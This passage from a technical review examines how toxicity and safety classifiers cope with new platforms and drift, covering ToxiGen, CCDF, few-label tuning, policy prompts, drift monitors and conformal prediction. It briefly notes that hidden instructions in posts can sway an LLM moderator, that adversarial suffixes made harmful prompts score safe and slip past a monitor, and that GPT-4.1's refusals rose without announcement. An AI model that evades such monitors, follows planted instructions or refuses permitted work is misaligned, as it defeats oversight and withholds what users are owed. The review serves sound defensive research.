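Implicit hate is rare in many corpora, but a language model can produce large amounts of it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *TOXIGEN* by prompting GPT-3 separately for toxic and harmless statements. They generated about equal numbers of each about every minority group, so that mentioning a group would not predict the label.

The method also used HateBERT to make 14,174 of the 274,186 statements harder to classify. As GPT-3 generated each word of a toxic statement, the method favoured words that made HateBERT more likely to classify the statement as harmless. For harmless statements, it favoured words that made a toxic classification more likely.

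They then fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers on the generated text and tested them on three human-written corpora. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on SBIC, from 0.60 to 0.67 on Implicit Hate and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate. A RoBERTa classifier gained 5 to 9 points. These gains can't come from just flagging more posts, because AUC doesn't depend on the flagging threshold. But even at the best result, the classifier ranks a harmless post above a hateful one 29% of the time.

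The labels are noisy because they come from the prompts. In a small sample generated without HateBERT, annotators agreed with the intended label for 95% of the harmless statements but only 68% of the toxic ones. With HateBERT, agreement on the toxic statements fell to 40%. Using HateBERT seems to have made some statements less toxic as well as harder to detect.

Generated implicit hate, such as that in ToxiGen, cannot always replace training data from the new platform. RoBERTa did far worse on ToxicChat's chatbot prompts after training on ToxiGen than after training on ToxicChat itself.

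### Relying less on single words

Deleting or masking suspicious words during training can also remove useful evidence, because a swear word often does indicate abuse. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to keep this evidence while removing the automatic association. Their method, CCDF, scores a comment using the full sentence, a list of suspicious words found in it, and a combination of both. At test time, it subtracts the effect of the words alone:

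$$\text{final score} = \text{score}(\text{sentence, words}) - \text{score}(\text{words only}).$$

For example, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier flagged a harmless tweet about legal rights because it contained "bullshit", but CCDF did not.

Lu and colleagues trained on the Founta tweets. With CCDF, RoBERTa's false positive rate on tweets with inoffensive identity words such as "gay" fell from 8.4% to 2.9%, while F1 on all test tweets stayed at about 92%. On 6,000 sentences people wrote to fool a classifier, reported F1 rose from 81.8% to 86.1%.

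That last gain is doubtful. Only 600 of the sentences are toxic, so flagging none would give an accuracy of 90%, and all the reported accuracies are between 91% and 92.4%. The F1 scores also don't fit these accuracies. A larger RoBERTa model with CCDF had an accuracy of 92.3% and an F1 of 86.4%, but with 600 toxic sentences, that accuracy would give a macro F1 of at most 84% or a class-weighted F1 of at least 90%. The evidence for fewer false alarms on familiar data is therefore stronger than the evidence for better transfer.

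### Unlabelled comments

A site can usually collect its own comments long before it has labels for them. It can use these comments to continue a language model's pretraining with masked language modelling, in which the model learns to fill in hidden words. This can teach the model the site's vocabulary, but not which comments the site would label toxic.

HateBERT is the best-known example of such further pretraining for abuse detection. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reports that HateBERT's developers used 1.5 million English Reddit posts. It also reports that later work applied the technique to social media text in 19 African languages and raised F1 by 1% to 30%. The gains may be larger in these languages because general models were trained on less text in them.

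The experiments with PEACE and CATCH don't show how much HateBERT's extra pretraining helps, since neither includes ordinary BERT. That pretraining also used text from Reddit, not from each new platform. A classifier for a site with unusual slang might benefit more from pretraining on the site's own comments.

Unlabelled comments can also be used for adversarial training, which *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes as a common approach. A second classifier learns to predict the platform from the main model's features, which requires platform names but no hate labels. The main model learns to detect hate while making the platform hard to predict. But if one platform has much more abuse than another, features that indicate abuse also help to predict the platform, so the main model may learn to discard them.

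### A few hundred labels

Labels from the new source can correct both unfamiliar language and a different labelling rule. Ren and colleagues took their classifier trained on OLID and continued training it on small samples from MLMA, the hate speech corpus in English, French and Arabic. With 500 labelled posts in each language, macro F1 changed as follows:

| Test language | No MLMA labels | 500 labels | Gain per 100 labels | Flagging everything |
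|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.51 | 1.6 points | 0.47 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.61 | 4.8 points | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.25 | 0.68 | 8.6 points | 0.42 |

The last column is calculated from the share of offensive posts in each test set. In English, where 88% of the posts are offensive, the adapted classifier is only 4 points better than a program that flags everything. The gains in French and Arabic are more convincing, but they come from learning the language as well as the corpus's labels. With smaller English samples of 50 or 200 labels, classifiers trained from the original language model always chose the more common class, and those trained further from the OLID classifier sometimes did too.

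Adapting to the English posts lowered macro F1 on OLID from 0.80 to an average of 0.44 across three runs (0.37, 0.69 and 0.25). If a third of the posts were offensive, a program that flagged every post would score about the same as the lowest run. Training on the new data may therefore have mainly made the classifier flag more posts. The drop on OLID matters if one classifier has to serve both sources, but not if the new site uses its own copy.

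Mixing in old examples prevents most of the damage. Ren and colleagues trained on about 6,500 MLMA posts in the three languages plus 30% as many OLID posts. The resulting model scored 0.54 on the English MLMA posts and 0.75 on OLID. The first 500 English labels had therefore already produced about three quarters of the gain in English.

A site with little toxicity may need more than 500 labels. If 8% of its comments are toxic, a random sample of 500 contains about 40 toxic ones. If the classifier catches 80% of those, the standard error of its recall is about 6 percentage points. The developer could label extra comments that the classifier scores as likely to be toxic, but would have to keep the random sample separate for choosing a threshold and measuring precision.

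### A written policy

A large language model can receive a site's rules as part of its prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that the site can then change its rules by editing the text instead of retraining a model. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives two example policies, a permissive one that removes only posts that explicitly dehumanize people for characteristics such as race or religion, and a strict one that removes anything that could be considered disrespectful. Only the strict policy would remove "You're an idiot."

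Written policies can work well for broad decisions. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 with a short policy came within 3 F1 points of LR-Guard, which Islam and colleagues had trained on that corpus. Written policies work less well when moderators have to distinguish several degrees of harm.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such distinctions on 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels by their risk of promoting hostility between men and women. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The table shows recall averaged over the four levels.

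| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 50% | 46% |
| Prompt with similar labelled examples | 65% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |

CaseLaw summarizes each post in a fixed format that preserves its most relevant phrases, then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the library and leave the models unchanged.

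This still requires moderators to change about 8,000 labels, if the revision affects the same share of the library as of the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues apparently did not retrain the fine-tuned model on the new labels. A model that kept applying the old policy could lose up to 15 points (a fifth of its 77%), so outdated labels are enough to explain the fine-tuned model's 11-point loss. Retraining it on the updated labels would make the comparison fairer.

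In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy in a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. The model's developer may have given it higher-priority instructions, and users can hide instructions in a post. Neumann and colleagues also warn that volunteer moderators would get less practice applying and discussing their community's rules. They recommend using language models to assist human moderators rather than replace them.

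### Choosing an approach for a new platform

| Needed from the new platform | Approach | Measured result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PEACE | 1 to 6 points of macro F1 above HateBERT | Weaker on subtle hate |
| Nothing | CATCH | 5 points above HateBERT | Needs target labels for the old data |
| Nothing | Pooled corpora | 6 points above prompting the same model | Conflicting labels |
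| Nothing | ToxiGen | 5 to 19 points of AUC | Noisy labels, narrow range of abuse |
| Unlabelled comments | Further pretraining | F1 gains of 1% to 30% in African languages | Does not teach the labelling rule |
| 500 labels | Further fine-tuning | 8 points of macro F1 in English | Can damage accuracy on the old data |
| Written policy | Prompting | 3 points of F1 below a trained classifier on ToxicChat, 27 points of recall below on Xiaohongshu | Weak on fine distinctions |

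These results come from different corpora and metrics, so they don't show how the approaches rank. A direct comparison would test all of them on one new platform and include a strong language model prompted with that platform's policy. Most of the older experiments lack that baseline, which may already match or outperform the specialized methods on broad yes-or-no decisions.

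## Detecting shift after deployment and updating the classifier

New comments arrive without labels, so a site's developers can't directly see when a classifier starts making more mistakes. They can monitor the comments and the classifier's scores for changes, or pay annotators to label a small sample. If they find a change, they have to decide whether a new threshold is enough or the classifier needs retraining.

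### What each signal can miss

Developers can look for shift without labeling new comments. They can compare the words in recent comments with those in older ones, track the average score or the share of comments flagged, and measure the classifier's uncertainty, which is highest for scores near 0.5. None of these methods measures accuracy, and each misses some changes.

| Change | Words in the comments | Scores and uncertainty | Random sample with new labels |
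|---|---|---|---|
| New topics or insults | Change if the new words are common | May stay the same | Reveals new errors |
| More toxicity of a familiar kind | May change little | Average score rises | Reveals the higher prevalence |
| New labelling rule | Stay the same | Stay the same | Reveals new errors if annotators apply the new rule |
| New version of the underlying model | Stay the same | Usually change | Reveals new errors |

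If a site starts counting insults aimed at politicians as toxic but people keep writing the same comments, the classifier's scores stay the same because they depend only on the text. The classifier makes more mistakes under the new rule, but monitoring without new labels can't detect them. Such monitoring can also miss a new insult, because if the classifier confidently treats it as harmless, neither the average score nor the uncertainty rises.

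A change in the scores can have more than one cause. A classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 flags 24.8% of comments when the prevalence of toxic comments is 8%. If it later flags 37.4%, prevalence may have risen to 29%, or the false positive rate may have risen to 0.34 while prevalence stayed at 8%.

Labelled samples can separate these cases, but they must be large when toxicity is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, a developer needs about 140 toxic comments. At a prevalence of 8%, that means labelling about 1,700 random comments. Labelling only flagged comments takes less work and measures precision, but it can't reveal the toxic comments the classifier missed.

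### DriftGuard's monitors

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combined labelled and unlabelled signals into a system that decides when to update a classifier. It compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch from the classifier's original source, using five kinds of monitor:

- Text distance compares how often short character sequences occur in the two batches.
- Identity attacks are comments that annotators marked as attacking an identity. The system measures the rise in their share and in the average attack score.
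- Uncertainty is the average of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where *p* is the toxicity score.
- Predicted toxicity covers the average score and the share of comments flagged.
- Missed toxicity is the share of all comments that are toxic but not flagged.

An update starts when any one monitor exceeds its threshold. Xin and colleagues tested this on a shift over time by training a classifier on older Civil Comments and applying it to 6,500 comments from 2017. They also tested a change of dataset rather than of time, training on Jigsaw's toxic comment data and then switching to DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool a classifier.

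| Monitor | Needs labels | Civil Comments, 2017 | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share flagged | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share missed | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

On the dated comments, only the monitors that need human labels raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues conclude that text distance, which needs no labels, is not enough on its own, but they set its threshold at 0.30, so high that even a switch to a different corpus did not reach it.

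They do not report how often the monitors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The threshold for missed toxicity is a rise of 0.005. With 6,500 comments, sampling error alone would produce a rise that large about once in 20 checks, and more often if the reference batch is small. Sampling error does not easily explain the observed rise of 0.012.

### How DriftGuard updates the classifier

After an alarm, the system selects 800 recent comments for retraining. The target mix is 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% identity attacks that the classifier probably missed, 25% harmless comments with high scores, and 15% comments with the most uncertain scores. The system then trains only a small set of added weights and the last layer, for one pass.

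Selecting these comments requires labels for all the candidates, so an update needs more than 800 labels. For DynaHate, Xin and colleagues used 1,500 labelled examples as candidates and another 1,500 to set the new threshold.

They compared this "hard mix" with 800 random recent comments, half of them toxic. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and share of missed toxicity.

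| Test data | Update | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, 2017 | None | 84.5% | 22% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments, 2017 | Random | 85.0% | 19–20% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments, 2017 | Hard mix | 87.8% | 21% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 63% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random | 81.7% | 59–70% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Hard mix | 85.2% | 71% | 60.1% |

The results for random updating are ranges because the reported figures are inconsistent. They imply that 33% of the Civil Comments test set and 43% of the DynaHate test set are toxic, while the other rows imply 50% and 55%. With either pair of percentages, the hard mix catches more toxic comments than random updating but also flags more harmless ones.

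On Civil Comments, the hard mix raised recall by 3 points without raising the false positive rate. On DynaHate, the updated classifier flagged 71% of harmless examples, and its macro F1 was almost the same as before the update (0.534 and 0.533).

Most of the recall gain on DynaHate could come from the new threshold. Xin and colleagues chose every threshold to reach 85% recall where possible, using old data for the original classifier and recent data for the updated ones. The hard mix reached 85.2%. Resetting the original classifier's threshold on the same recent data might have raised its recall just as much, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the method with full retraining, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using only 800 comments.

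### Alarms based on scores alone

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a label-free monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts to chatbots. The monitor compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 5% of the reference scores and 45% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.40. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

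All the shifts in these experiments are simulated. Each stream has 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests. Even the "temporal" condition inserts public jailbreak prompts at a chosen point instead of comparing earlier and later traffic. The experiments therefore measure how quickly the monitor reacts to a sudden increase in harmful prompts, not whether it detects a fall in accuracy.

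The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. In 87% of them, the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, these alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a separate simulation, harmful prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected them in at least 80% of streams.

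The monitor can miss attacks that lower a classifier's scores. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. It could also miss coded insults in a comment section, because they get low scores, as harmless comments do.

Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the streams of 500 harmless prompts triggered a false alarm. At these rates, a site with 100,000 comments a day would get about 4 to 19 false alarms daily. When Leong made the traffic more varied by mixing ordinary prompts with creative writing, code and longer conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

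### Conformal prediction after an alarm

Conformal prediction gives each comment a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. Suppose a site has 99 labelled comments for calibration. For each one, it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, which is high when the classifier was badly wrong. It then sorts these numbers and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. With *n* calibration comments and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, the general rule is to take the number in position

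$$\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil .$$

For a new comment, the site keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the comment has a toxicity score of 0.9, the site keeps only the label "toxic". If the score is 0.6, the site keeps both labels, so it sends the comment to a moderator.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label for at least 90% of comments on average. It assumes that the calibration comments and the new comment are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. The new comment's number is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

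Even with 90% coverage guaranteed, more than 10% of automatic decisions can be wrong. If half of the comments keep both labels, those always count as covered, so up to 20% of the decisions on the other half can be wrong.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. One remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. This can restore coverage if the weights are accurate and the labelling rule has not changed.

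Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones. The table shows how often the set contained the correct label.

| Classifier | Before shift | Jailbreaks, unweighted | Jailbreaks, weighted | Paraphrases, unweighted | Paraphrases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
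| Llama Guard | 89.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Weighting helped substantially only for DeBERTa. For the other three classifiers, the logistic regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight. Compressing each prompt's features to 32 numbers prevented this for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and their coverage on jailbreaks rose to 88.5% and 89.5%. Leong did not test this compression on paraphrases.

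Some of the recovered coverage could come from prediction sets that contain both labels, which leave the decision to moderators. Leong did not measure how often this happened. The test was also extreme, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt counted as harmful.

### When the underlying language model changes

Some toxicity classifiers are small models whose input is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from each comment. If a developer replaces the language model but keeps the classifier, the classifier receives different inputs for the same comments.

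Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes on 10,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings from Qwen models, then added random noise to the test embeddings. AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Still, a 12-point drop in average confidence would probably set off an uncertainty monitor like DriftGuard's.

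The simulated change is much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of size 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree. Their formula adds noise of this size to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1, so the noise has a total length of about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60,$$

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a similar collapse after adding one small fixed vector to every embedding. That should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged, so the code may differ from the description.

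Tests with real model updates are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful prompts from the internal states of four base models. The classifiers still worked when applied unchanged to later models built from these. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models after training such classifiers. The AUC of classifiers transferred from another model changed by only about one point, while classifiers trained on the same model lost more. Both studies used prompts to chatbots, so the loss may differ for toxic comments.

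Developers can measure this loss before switching models by running the same labelled comments through both versions. If accuracy falls, they can retrain the small classifier on the new embeddings with the old labels, which are still valid because neither the comments nor the labelling rule has changed.

### When a scoring service changes

A site that gets its toxicity scores from an outside service may not know when the service changes its model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to rescore about 99,000 sentence openings that it had first scored by September 2020. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023. The texts were identical, so the drop is evidence that the service itself changed.

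Some of the fall may come from how the texts were selected. The dataset was built to include many sentences that scored high in 2020, and some of those scores were probably too high by chance. A retrained model would tend to score such sentences lower. The change still affected research results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark, one model moved from 35th to 23rd place in toxicity, although its text was the same. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them.

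Language models used as moderators can also change. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 on the same Reddit moderation task. Median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40 and precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. A change in a model's output probabilities doesn't always alter its moderation decisions, so this count doesn't show how often accuracy changed.

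OpenAI's moderation service appears more stable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested it repeatedly on Wikipedia articles from July to September 2025 and found that its decisions did not change between public updates. By contrast, GPT-4.1's rate of refusing to repeat articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% over two weeks in August, without an announcement. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. A site can avoid automatic upgrades by requesting a dated version, such as the one from September 2024 listed in OpenAI's *Moderations*.

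Perspective API will run until the end of 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and does not offer direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare replacements with it. A site that used Perspective can also save the scores of its own comments before the shutdown, but it needs human labels to find out whether a replacement that gives different scores is more accurate.

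A site can detect unannounced updates to a toxicity-scoring service by sending it the same few hundred comments every day. Since the comments never change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the service.

### When and on what to retrain

After an alarm, labelling a random sample of recent comments helps show whether the classifier needs retraining. If its AUC on the sample is as high as before but its precision or recall has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If AUC has fallen, the choice of retraining data depends on the cause. Recent comments are needed to cover new topics, and in Florio and colleagues' study of Italian tweets, recent data was more useful than a larger set of old data. If the labelling rule has changed, the old labels that conflict with the new rule need to be corrected.

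After retraining on difficult comments, such as DriftGuard's hard mix, the site needs a separate random sample to compare the old classifier, the old classifier with a new threshold, and the retrained one. It also needs to label random samples on a regular schedule, even when no monitor raises an alarm, because monitoring without labels can miss new insults and changes in how people judge familiar ones.
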